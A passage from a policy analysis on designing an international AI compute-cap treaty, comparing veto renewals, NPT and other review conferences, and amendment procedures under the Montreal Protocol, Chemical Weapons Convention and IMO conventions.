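Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council in which the United States and China would each have a veto, and these vetoes would protect the Council's default in the same way.

The number of states with a veto also affects a measure's chance of survival. If each of these states independently has a 95% chance of accepting each renewal, the chance that the measure survives is 0.95 raised to the product of the number of states and the number of renewals.

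| States with a veto | Survives one renewal | Survives five renewals | Survives ten renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| 5 | 77% | 28% | 8% |
| 10 | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

If a ten-state treaty could be extended only by mutual consent, each party would in effect have a veto. Even if each were very likely to agree, a treaty that needed renewal every year would probably not last five years. A two-year or five-year term would require fewer renewals, but the cap would become looser between renewals.

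The calculation exaggerates the danger in ordinary years. Governments that supported a measure last year usually support it again, and the Council routinely extends peacekeeping missions. The North Korea panel was renewed fourteen times, although any of five states could have blocked each renewal. But that record was a poor guide to the next vote once Russia, at war in Ukraine, was buying North Korean weapons. A crisis over Taiwan or a new dispute over chip exports might threaten an AI agreement in the same way. If one happened in a renewal year, either government could use the renewal to pressure the other.

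Permanent members of the Security Council mostly vote on restrictions that apply to other countries. Russia could veto the renewal of the North Korea panel without giving up anything it valued. In a vote to renew an AI cap, the United States and China would be deciding on limits to their own companies. Each would therefore have a stronger reason to end the cap, but also a reason to hesitate, since the other would be free to race as well. A government that thought it was ahead would hesitate less.

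The United States and China could also withdraw from the agreement. Russia could not repeal the North Korea sanctions, so it had to disregard them, but a state that could not repeal an AI cap could leave instead. The reverse veto would therefore protect the cap only against a state that wanted looser limits but was unwilling to be seen leaving. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, other countries would have less freedom, because they would depend on the United States and China to end restrictions that no longer served a purpose.

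China's record suggests that it might block less often than Russia. All fifteen of China's vetoes since 2007 were cast jointly with Russia, and it has often abstained when Russia vetoed alone, as it did on the North Korea panel. On a two-member AI council, however, China could not leave the blocking to another country. The United States has been willing for decades to block alone on a subject it cares about. It has cast 94 vetoes since 1970, most often on drafts it considered harmful to Israel.

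### Time limits as a check on lock-in

The strongest argument for a time limit is that an open-ended measure can outlast the reasons for it. The UN Charter's voting rule is an example. At the 1945 drafting conference, some states warned that naming the permanent members in the text might keep the UN from adapting as the distribution of power changed. The major powers insisted on the veto, arguing that they could not be expected to act on decisions they had not agreed to. An amendment now needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, so each can block any change to its own veto. France and Britain still hold theirs, although they have not used them since shortly after the Cold War.

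Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China control of their proposed council for much the same reason the major powers gave in 1945 for their control of the Security Council. If a third country became a leading AI state in 2040, it would need the consent of both to gain a seat with a veto. If the treaty had a fixed term, the third country could bargain for that seat as a condition of signing the next agreement, but any of the three could also refuse to sign.

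States can also use open-ended measures in ways that few Council members foresaw. In November 1990 the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" against Iraq to reverse the invasion of Kuwait and restore peace in the area. The authorisation had no end date, and the reverse veto protected it from repeal. The United States later cited it, together with other resolutions from the period, as a legal justification for invading Iraq in 2003. If it had expired after a year, the United States would have had to ask the Council for a new authorisation.

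In 2024, Russia and China similarly argued that the sanctions on North Korea had failed to end its nuclear programme and had harmed ordinary people. China's representative said that sanctions should not be "set in stone". Russia's dealings with North Korea make its motives doubtful. Even so, governments that impose a restriction should have to show from time to time that it still works. An AI cap might deserve the same scrutiny if it kept useful medical or scientific systems from poorer countries for decades.

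An end date is a crude way to get that scrutiny when some states have vetoes, because it moves the decision from one powerful state to another. Yearly expiry of the Iraq sanctions would have helped Iraqis only if France, Russia or China had chosen to block renewal. Caron's proposal would give states without vetoes a say. In a ten-party AI treaty, the cap could continue until eight parties voted to end it, with no vetoes. The United States and China might refuse such a rule if they feared that the other eight would end the cap and let everyone race, though each could still cap its own companies.

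Negotiators could also put end dates only on the powers that are easiest to abuse, such as the permission for "protective actions", up to military strikes, in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Like the Council's authorisation of 1990, this permission has no end date of its own. If it expired every two years unless the parties renewed it, a single veto could end it, but the cap and the inspections would stay in force.

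## Case evidence: review conferences in treaties that do not expire

An end date makes the parties reconsider a treaty, but it also gives one state the chance to end it. A review conference is meant to make them reconsider without that risk. The parties meet on a fixed schedule to assess how the treaty is working, and if they cannot agree, it stays in force unchanged. Because a failed review has no automatic consequence, governments may feel free to let it fail. Several treaties with no end date, covering nuclear, biological, chemical and certain conventional weapons, have had such reviews for decades.

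### How a review works

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the longest record of review conferences. It guaranteed one, five years after it came into force in 1970, and let a majority of the parties call more at five-year intervals. They always did, and in 1995 they committed to holding one every five years. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) lists preparatory meetings for the next cycle in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, followed by a conference in New York in 2031.

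Governments submit working papers and national reports on what they have done. The conference examines disarmament, the spread of weapons and civilian nuclear energy, then tries to agree on a final document that assesses the past five years and sets out next steps. The document is a political commitment and does not amend the treaty.

By custom, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty adopt a review conference's final document by consensus, meaning that no state objects. The rules of procedure also allow a two-thirds majority to adopt a substantive decision once efforts at consensus have failed, but the parties have never adopted a final document that way. Most of the next steps fall to the five nuclear-weapon states, which could ignore a text that others had adopted over their objections.

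### Six conferences since 1995

| Year | Final document | What it contained, or what blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Agreed | 13 practical steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | None | Disputes over the agenda and over how far the promises of 2000 still counted |
| 2010 | Agreed | A 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | None | The United States rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
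| 2022 | None | Russia rejected references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant |
| 2026 | None | The United States and Iran could not agree on wording about Iran's nuclear programme |

The two agreed documents had mixed results. *Is the NPT too big to fail?* (Gaillot 2026) counts both among the treaty's successes. But one of the 13 steps was to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. At the 2005 conference, two-thirds of the opening statements stressed the need for more effective progress on the steps, according to the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*.

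The 2010 plan asked the nuclear-weapon states to report on disarmament in 2014, and all five did. The 2010 document also called for a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Global Issues' *U.N. Nuke Meet Ends with Good Intentions and Empty Promises* (2010) described this as the document's one concrete achievement on a make-or-break issue. The conference never took place, and the dispute over holding it caused the 2015 review to fail.

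The parties came close to consensus in 2022 but deadlocked over Zaporizhzhia, according to the European Leadership Network's *When the cornerstone cracks*. They came close again in May 2026. The conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft in the middle of the second week, which left more time than usual to negotiate, according to Saar's *No Outcome, No Excuse*. Over the next two weeks he cut it from thirteen pages to eight. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that he dropped paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected. The five nuclear-weapon states also worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals.

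By the last day, 22 May, one paragraph was still in brackets because the parties had not agreed on it. The United States insisted that it include the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected them, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

Elbahtimy explains that a president can formally submit a draft at this point, which forces any objector to block it publicly. Viet, wanting to remain neutral, chose not to, so no government had to do so. The United States then proposed that the conference at least adopt the paragraphs on improving future reviews as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia, China and Iran did not, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

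### What the failures changed

None of the failures changed any state's legal duties. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, made this point on the day the 2026 conference closed (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency still inspects nuclear sites under separate agreements that do not depend on the conference. Wan notes in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (2026) that no state has left the treaty since North Korea in 2003.

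The parties did lose some modest improvements in how they hold one another to account. The 2015 draft would have required the nuclear-weapon states to report on disarmament at the preparatory meetings of 2017 and 2019, according to the United Nations University's *Why 2015 NPT Review Conference Fell Apart*. Early drafts in 2026 would have had them present their reports in open discussion during every cycle. The last draft, which was also not adopted, limited this to the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary". Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, adds that the draft would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010.

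Successive failures also keep the parties from responding to new technology. The first draft in 2026 referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, and proposals on the subject had broad support, but the last draft dropped the reference. In October 2026, Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* concluded that the conference had failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The parties will not hold another full review until 2031.

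Governments may also be losing interest. Flatoff and Kimball put attendance in 2026 at 130 of 191 parties, whereas 175 of 178 attended in 1995. Only four countries sent a minister to give their opening statement, according to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026). Governments had a stronger reason to attend in 1995, when an absence counted against every option for extending the treaty.

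The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) returned to the subject in late November, six months after the conference. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

### Biological weapons: reports that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons. It binds 189 countries but has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The parties have tried to make up for this at review conferences. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added vaccine plants and biological defence programmes. These confidence-building measures are politically but not legally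 binding. For decades, fewer than half of the parties submitted this information in a typical year, and nobody has the authority to check its accuracy.

The 1991 review came closer to producing real verification than any other. The parties set up a group of government experts to study possible methods from a scientific standpoint, and agreed that a majority of parties could call a special conference to consider the results. The experts assessed 21 methods and reported in 1993. A majority asked for the conference, which met in 1994 and opened negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. At the review conference that December, it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the parties suspended the meeting for a year.

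A review therefore led to seven years of negotiation on inspections, although the treaty would not have lapsed without it. This was possible because the early steps needed only an expert study and a majority. The protocol itself needed consensus among the negotiators, so one powerful government was able to stop it.

The parties are now trying again through a working group that their 2022 review created. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group on 7 December 2026 that AI could greatly increase the threat of biological weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat 2026, *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat*). Governments are still discussing how the convention should get scientific advice, and UNIDIR held dialogues on the subject this year (Lopez Conte 2026, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*).

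### Chemical weapons: a vote outside the review

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and a board of independent scientists that reports before each five-yearly review. If the parties cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance within 24 hours, they can decide it by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

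The Chemical Weapons Convention's review conferences produced agreed documents in 2003, 2008 and 2013. The 2018 and 2023 conferences did not, mainly because of disputes over Syria's use of chemical weapons. The parties could have voted on a document in both years but kept to consensus, as the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have done.

The parties did vote on Syria at a special session in June 2018, five months before the failed review. They decided by 82 votes to 24 that the inspectorate should identify who had used chemical weapons there. The year before, Russia had used its veto to end the Security Council's own investigation. A third of the members can require a special session, so the governments that wanted one did not have to wait for the next scheduled session or persuade Russia. Syria refused to cooperate with the investigators, who nevertheless named its air force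 as responsible for several attacks. In 2021 the parties suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote.

The scheduled review conference reached no decision on the most serious breach in the treaty's history, but a special session called to address the breach did. That session considered a single proposal, whose supporters were willing to pass it on a divided vote. A review covers the whole treaty, so a government can hold up agreement on everything to block one paragraph.

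### Is failure cheap or merely survivable?

This record could mean that states let reviews fail because failure has so few consequences for them, or that treaties last because they can survive failed reviews. Observers of the 2026 conference divided roughly along these lines. Elbahtimy rejects the "self-soothing" argument that a missing document does not matter, because a treaty also depends on political authority and its members' continued investment. The European Leadership Network is less worried, arguing that the treaty continues to function and that events outside the conference affect it far more than the conference does. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) finds both views partly right and compares the reviews with the annual climate conferences, which often produce weak outcomes but preserve transparency and keep states talking.

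There is good evidence that states suffer little for causing a review conference to fail. Russia was the only state to block agreement in 2022. Four years later it had not become more isolated, and the final draft omitted the paragraphs it opposed on Zaporizhzhia and North Korea. Viet then chose not to table the draft, which spared the other objectors from blame. Finke relies on reputational damage to make states comply with an AI agreement, but governments had several ways to avoid that damage at these conferences.

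There is also a strong case that treaties without an expiry date survive disputes better. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty had needed an agreed review every five years to stay in force, it would have ended in 1980, when its second review failed. New START needed its parties' agreement to continue, and it expired in February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived disputes over two wars that its members were fighting while a review conference met.

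The 1995 decision to make the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent may not explain why later review conferences failed. Two of the four conferences before 1995 ended without a final declaration, compared with four of the six since. With so few conferences, the difference could easily be chance. Relations between the major powers are also much worse now than in 2000 or 2010, when the conferences did agree on a declaration.

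Both readings can be right because both follow from the treaty continuing by default. Whether that default is good depends on how long the existing rules stay useful. The nuclear treaty's main ban remains useful, so its parties can go a long time without new text, although Wan worries that the treaty could still become irrelevant. A numerical AI cap could become irrelevant much faster.

### Testing a three-year review of an AI cap

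The two MIRI-linked drafts provide for a review every three years. Suppose a cap on training computation could change only at a review. The table shows how much algorithmic progress, at the rates discussed earlier, would loosen the cap before the first successful review.

| Failed reviews before one succeeds | Years without a change | Twofold progress a year | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
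| None | 3 | 8 times looser | 27 times | 1,000 times |
| One | 6 | 64 times | 729 times | 1 million times |
| Two | 9 | 512 times | about 19,700 times | 1 billion times |

Two of the nuclear treaty's six reviews since 1995 succeeded. If an AI agreement had the same success rate and each review were independent of the last, the chance that its first three reviews would all fail would be about 30% (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔). Except at the slowest rate, even the first row is too loose for a cap meant to stay within a factor of ten. The agreement therefore needs a faster procedure for changing its numbers, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the review should deal with what that procedure cannot change, such as inspection rights, the research restrictions and who sits on the Executive Council.

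Under that draft, only the United States and China could block a decision at a review. This would have prevented some of the nuclear treaty's failures. The 2022 text would have passed because only Russia objected, but the 2015 text would still have failed because the United States objected. In 2026 Iran could not have blocked the paragraph about itself, and the result would have depended on whether China accepted it. Fewer vetoes would help, but the states with the most to lose from tighter limits would still have theirs.

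Governments have tried to start work on binding AI rules at a review conference. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices, and its 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to review it (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

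Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. The first proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. In the final hours, "protocol" became "an instrument". At two in the morning the text still included "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions. Russia would accept neither, and by half past three the parties had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status they left open. Amnesty International's *Geneva* reported that Russia and the United States were also the opponents when the previous review failed in 2021.

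A consensus review can still produce law when no major power is determined to resist. The same convention's first review, in 1995, adopted a binding ban on blinding laser weapons. Few armies depended on those weapons, whereas frontier AI is already central to the plans of the states that would have to agree to a cap.

### What a review needs in order to change anything

A review should rely on findings from a body whose reports the parties cannot edit line by line. Independent scientists already advise the chemical weapons reviews. Before each review of an AI agreement, the technical body could publish a finding on how capable a model trained just under the cap had become. The United States and China could dispute that finding, but they could not delete it the way the nuclear-weapon states deleted paragraphs in New York.

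States have also made decisions without consensus under the chemical weapons treaty and in the International Atomic Energy Agency. In June 2025 the agency's 35-member Board of Governors considered its inspectors' findings and voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its obligations. Less than a year later, the review conference could not agree on a paragraph about Iran. The board's decision did not bring Iran back into compliance. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the vote, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. But by October 2026 the agency had reported Iran to the Security Council, according to Arms Control Today.

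This contrast is relevant to a disagreement about whether reviews should cover regional disputes. Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that reviews should not focus on these disputes, even if they cannot ignore them, and Chatham House takes a similar view. Saar thinks the disputes are part of the danger the treaty exists to reduce, so leaving them out would weaken the result. In an AI agreement, the equivalent dispute would be an accusation that a party had trained a forbidden model. A review every three years would be too slow to deal with that, and the accusation could block everything else on the agenda. A standing council that, like the agency's board, votes on inspectors' reports would handle it better.

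A duty to vote is the rarest of the three conditions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposed one once, when it required the parties to decide on its extension in 1995. Resolution 2231 had a more useful version. If no member of the Security Council submitted a draft to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted, the Council's president had to submit one and put it to a vote within the thirty days. South Korea did so when it held the presidency in September 2025. Under such a rule, Viet would have had to put the draft to a vote in New York, and each objector would have had to vote against it on the record.

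An AI agreement could adopt that rule without asking the leading states to give up their vetoes. The chair of each review would have to put the technical body's recommendations to a recorded vote by a fixed day. A simple majority could call an extra session between reviews, as the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention did in 1994. A change that bound the United States or China would still need that government's consent. If it refused, the old rules would remain, and the vote would only make the refusal public. Russia publicly vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel and accepted the criticism, so a recorded vote would probably move a hesitant government more than a determined one.

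## Case evidence: changing technical limits without reopening the treaty

A treaty without an end date can stay useful if its parties can change its numbers and lists more easily than the rest of its text. These changes do not require consensus at a review conference, and the treaty continues if the parties fail to agree on a change. Treaties on the ozone layer, chemical weapons and shipping all have such a procedure, but they differ in who votes, how long a change takes, and whether it binds a state that opposed it.

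### The Montreal Protocol: cuts by qualified majority

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its parties can change the size or timing of the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers through an adjustment. Adding a new chemical or altering the rules requires an amendment, which needs ratification.

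An adjustment goes through four steps under Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as the parties have since revised it:

1. The parties assess the existing limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels.
2. The secretariat sends out any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they cannot, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that it also has a majority among the developing countries and a majority among the other parties.
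4. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the official notice goes out, unless the parties choose another date.

The 1987 text favoured large consumers by requiring the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. In 1990 the parties replaced that condition with the two separate majorities, in an amendment published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power in the same way, a state with more than half of the parties' computing power could block any change alone.

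At four meetings the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The dates in the table are from UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003).

| Meeting | Adjustments took effect after | Amendment took effect after |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 9 months | 26 months |
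| Beijing, December 1999 | 8 months | 27 months |

The gap is larger than the table suggests, because an adjustment binds all parties on the day it takes effect, while an amendment binds only those that have ratified it. The Beijing amendment added one more chemical, bromochloromethane, but still took more than two years.

The adjustments made the limits much stricter. The 1987 text first held each country's yearly consumption of the main CFCs to its 1986 level. The limit was to fall to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. After the adjustments of 1990 and 1992, the limit was 25% from January 1994 and zero from January 1996, except for uses that the parties agreed were essential. Developed countries therefore had to end most consumption two and a half years before the original text would have required them to halve it. Developing countries had more time, and production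 to meet their basic needs could continue in declining amounts until 2010. Some adjustments were small. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* includes one from 1995 that lowered a figure from 3.1 to 2.8 in the cap on HCFCs, which companies used as substitutes for CFCs.

This is good evidence that a majority procedure can tighten a numerical limit quickly and repeatedly, but weaker evidence that the leading AI states would use one. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage every year, so the ozone parties used adjustments to move faster than they had planned. The parties to an AI cap would need adjustments just to keep the cap as strict as it was at signing. Manufacturers also had substitutes for CFCs, and giving up CFCs gave a country's rivals no military advantage. Finally, the protocol penalized countries that stayed outside by requiring parties to ban imports of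 the controlled chemicals from them within a year of its entry into force.

### Chemical weapons: adding the Novichok agents

An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1, which contains the most toxic agents, did not change between 1997 and 2020, although scientific publications and memoirs had described another family of Soviet nerve agents, the Novichoks. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison Sergey Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

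Guatemala and Russia both suggested changing the annex in April 2018, but the procedure starts only when a party submits a formal proposal, and none did until October. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle 2022) describes what happened next.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submit a joint proposal |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits its own proposals, in five parts |
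| Mid-December 2018 | The organisation's Director-General evaluates the joint proposal |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council approves the joint proposal by consensus, from which Russia dissociates itself |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council votes to reject Russia's package, largely because one part does not meet the criteria for Schedule 1 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the approval, and Burundi objects to the rejection |
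| 27 November 2019 | The conference of all parties adopts both proposals by consensus, Russia's in a modified form |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect |

Any party may propose a change to the annex. The Council's decision becomes final if no party objects within 90 days, but a single objection sends the matter to the full conference, where a two-thirds majority can outvote the objector. One state can therefore delay a change but not veto it, and a change that passes binds every party.

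The changes took effect 180 days after the Director-General's formal notice, according to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 amendment*. Kelle gives the effective date as 20 June. The process took almost twenty months from the first formal proposal. Without the objections, the joint proposal could have taken effect around October 2019, about eight months earlier. Russia used those months to revise its package and get it adopted together with the proposal it had objected to. The Director-General confirmed the consensus on both in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019).

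Russia may have found the change easy to accept because listing a chemical does not change whether it is legal as a weapon. Under what lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, the convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The ban therefore covered the Novichoks before 2020, and the listing added duties to declare them and admit inspectors.

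In August 2020, months after the parties had added several nerve agents to the schedules in response to an earlier attack, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not in any schedule. Its structure combined features of several of the newly added agents. The poisoning still fell under the general ban. Kelle recommended that the parties reaffirm the general-purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference, but the conference failed.

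An AI treaty could be built the same way. Its main text could ban the development of superintelligence in general terms, while a compute threshold in an annex determined which training runs states had to report and open to inspection. The ban would still apply if the threshold became outdated, and a developer could not defend a dangerous model by pointing out that it was trained with less compute than the threshold. But no one has a test for dangerous AI systems as reliable as the laboratory tests that identify a nerve agent in a blood sample, so inspectors would still depend on the threshold to decide which training runs to examine.

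### Shipping: silence as acceptance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, needed a faster amendment procedure because its old one had failed. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, known as SOLAS. Each needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and none got enough to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*. In 1974 governments adopted a new convention that included all six.

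The 1974 convention reversed the default for most of its technical annexes by treating a government's silence as acceptance, a procedure called tacit acceptance. Governments propose and adopt a change in the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee. The change counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year if the committee chooses, unless more than a third of the parties object or the objecting parties together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The IMO reports that such changes generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

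Most governments probably did not oppose the amendments of the 1960s but never completed the paperwork to accept them, and under the old rule inaction counted as rejection. In October 2025 Brazil's delegate told an IMO meeting that explicit acceptance "simply does not work" because national approval is complicated and can take too long (Climate Home News, 2025).

Tacit acceptance gives a dissenting government more freedom than a Montreal adjustment does. If it objects in time, it does not have to apply the change, even if the change takes effect for everyone else. This freedom is worth little in shipping because a ship without the required certificates cannot get insurance or bank loans, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. An AI developer, by contrast, can train a model without using foreign ports. If the United States objected to a lower cap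 and could keep the old one, American laboratories would lose nothing, and China would have little reason to accept the lower cap.

### The dispute over a carbon price for ships

Tacit acceptance applies only after governments have adopted a change, so determined opponents will try to block its adoption. This happened with the IMO's Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard for ships and charge those that exceed it. The IMO planned to add the framework to an annex of its pollution convention, MARPOL, through tacit acceptance. Governments approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Formal adoption that October required a two-thirds majority of the MARPOL parties voting.

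Before the October meeting, the United States threatened governments that supported the framework with sanctions, visa restrictions, tariffs and port fees. At the meeting it proposed explicit acceptance, under which the framework would take effect only after two-thirds of the parties, representing more than half of the world's fleet, had accepted it. Its negotiator argued that tacit acceptance, the usual method, was not appropriate for such significant measures. Just over twenty governments supported the proposal and a larger group did not. The chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, found a clear majority for tacit acceptance, but after further protests he sent the question to a working group. On 17 October the parties voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

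The postponed session never resumed. When the committee met again, from 30 November to 4 December 2026, governments agreed only on an outline for a new legal text. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned, and that the first compliance period would begin in 2030. IMO head Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided outcome would complicate later work on guidelines and verification.

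The opponents also questioned whether a charge belongs in the annex at all. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that several delegations considered mandatory contributions to be outside the annex's scope. The same dispute can arise under any treaty with both a light and a heavy procedure for making changes. In an AI treaty, cutting a limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would clearly be a technical adjustment. It would be much less clear whether the parties could use the light procedure to start counting the computation a model uses when answering, or to restrict a new kind of research. *Article VIII* of the draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let the technical staff redefine which research is restricted, which goes much further than changing a number. Negotiators could avoid some disputes by listing in the treaty every change that the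 light procedure covers.

The framework was a new and expensive policy, so it tested tacit acceptance harder than most safety rules do. But a lower AI cap would also be expensive for the companies it restrained, and the United States might resist it. The episode shows how much a powerful government can delay a change even when it has no veto and the rules favour the other side.

### Speed compared with the ageing of an AI cap

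The table compares the procedures and shows how much a fixed compute cap would loosen while a change went through. It uses Ho's low estimate and best guess for algorithmic progress, which are twofold and tenfold a year.

| Procedure | Who decides | Binds an objector? | Time taken | Loosening at twofold | Loosening at tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Two-thirds, with majorities of developing and other countries | Yes | 14–16 months from proposal | 2.2–2.5 times | 15–22 times |
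| Montreal amendment | Each state, by ratifying | No | 19–27 months from adoption | 3–5 times | 38–180 times |
| Chemical weapons annex (Novichok) | Council, or all parties if one objects | Yes | 20 months from proposal | 3 times | 45 times |
| Tacit acceptance (SOLAS) | Committee, unless a third of parties or half the tonnage objects | No | 18–24 months | 2.8–4 times | 32–100 times |

If progress is twofold a year, any of these procedures could keep a cap within a factor of ten of its original strictness, as long as the parties started a new change as soon as the last one took effect. If progress is tenfold a year, none of them could. Even the ozone parties, who had the fastest procedure, did not use it continuously. They agreed on adjustments in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997 and 1999, and the next two came in 2007 and 2018, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*.

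New limits under these treaties take effect slowly partly because shipowners have to refit vessels and chemical companies have to convert plants. A developer can cancel a planned training run in a day, so an AI treaty could shorten the last stage to a few weeks. The emergency cuts in the draft by Scher and colleagues would take effect at once. The parties could also set each new cap at the level they expect to need when it takes effect. If they expected tenfold progress during a one-year delay, they would set the cap at a tenth of the level they wanted on the day of the vote.

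### Whether states would hand a security limit to a majority

No government has yet let a majority decide how much of a strategically important technology it may have. The Montreal Protocol covers industrial chemicals, and the annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention lists only agents that the convention already forbids as weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives each nuclear-weapon state a veto over amendments. The United States resisted the IMO's ordinary procedure when it was used for a charge on ship fuel, so it would probably resist a majority vote on AI even more strongly.

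Negotiators could narrow the majority's power, for example by letting it lower the cap by no more than a factor of ten in any year and never below a floor written into the treaty. A government would then know when it signed how low the cap could go. Negotiators could also limit each vote to a question of fact. Suppose the treaty aimed to keep developers below the capability that 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve at signing. The parties would have settled the political question once, and the technical body would only have to measure how far training methods had improved and recalculate the cap. A government that objected to the new cap would be disputing a measurement rather than defending its freedom to build something more capable.

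That defence weakens when the measurement is poor. Ho's interval for the yearly gain in efficiency runs from twofold to fiftyfold, so American and Chinese experts could each argue in good faith for the figure they prefer. The treaty would need a rule for choosing within the range, such as taking the median of several laboratories' estimates. Governments would bargain hard over that rule, but they would do so only once.

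### Limits that can move in only one direction

A light procedure may allow limits to change in only one direction. Every CFC adjustment described above made the limits stricter, whereas Finke's procedure for AI can only raise the cap.

An AI treaty would run into trouble if its parties could adjust technical limits in only one direction. If they could only raise the cap, they could not lower it to offset algorithmic progress. If they could only lower it, a government that expected safety research to succeed would fear that regaining the use of larger models would require a full amendment, which one state might block. A one-way rule would also fail if the parties needed to lower the ban threshold while raising the reporting threshold.

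Requiring a larger majority to raise the cap than to lower it would address most of this. In a treaty with ten parties, six votes might lower the cap and eight might raise it. This asymmetry is reasonable because lowering the cap too far blocks some useful research until the next vote, while raising it too far may let a developer train a model that nobody can recall once copies exist. States that expect to gain most from AI would still, correctly, see the rule as biased against them.

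### Scheduled tightening

A permanent treaty becomes nearly useless if one state can block every adjustment. The 1960 SOLAS convention stayed in force for years with outdated rules because too few governments acted. An American or Chinese veto could likewise leave the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues outdated. A state that found the cap inconvenient could wait for that to happen instead of leaving or breaking the treaty.

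The remedy is to make the stricter limit the default. The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol did this with its largest cut, a limit of 50% from July 1998, which was to apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with slightly more than a third of consumption could therefore keep the cut on schedule even if all the others objected. The clause was never tested, because the adjustments had replaced the cut with a faster phase-out well before 1998. The case therefore shows that governments will sign such a schedule, but not whether they would keep to it when doing so became difficult.

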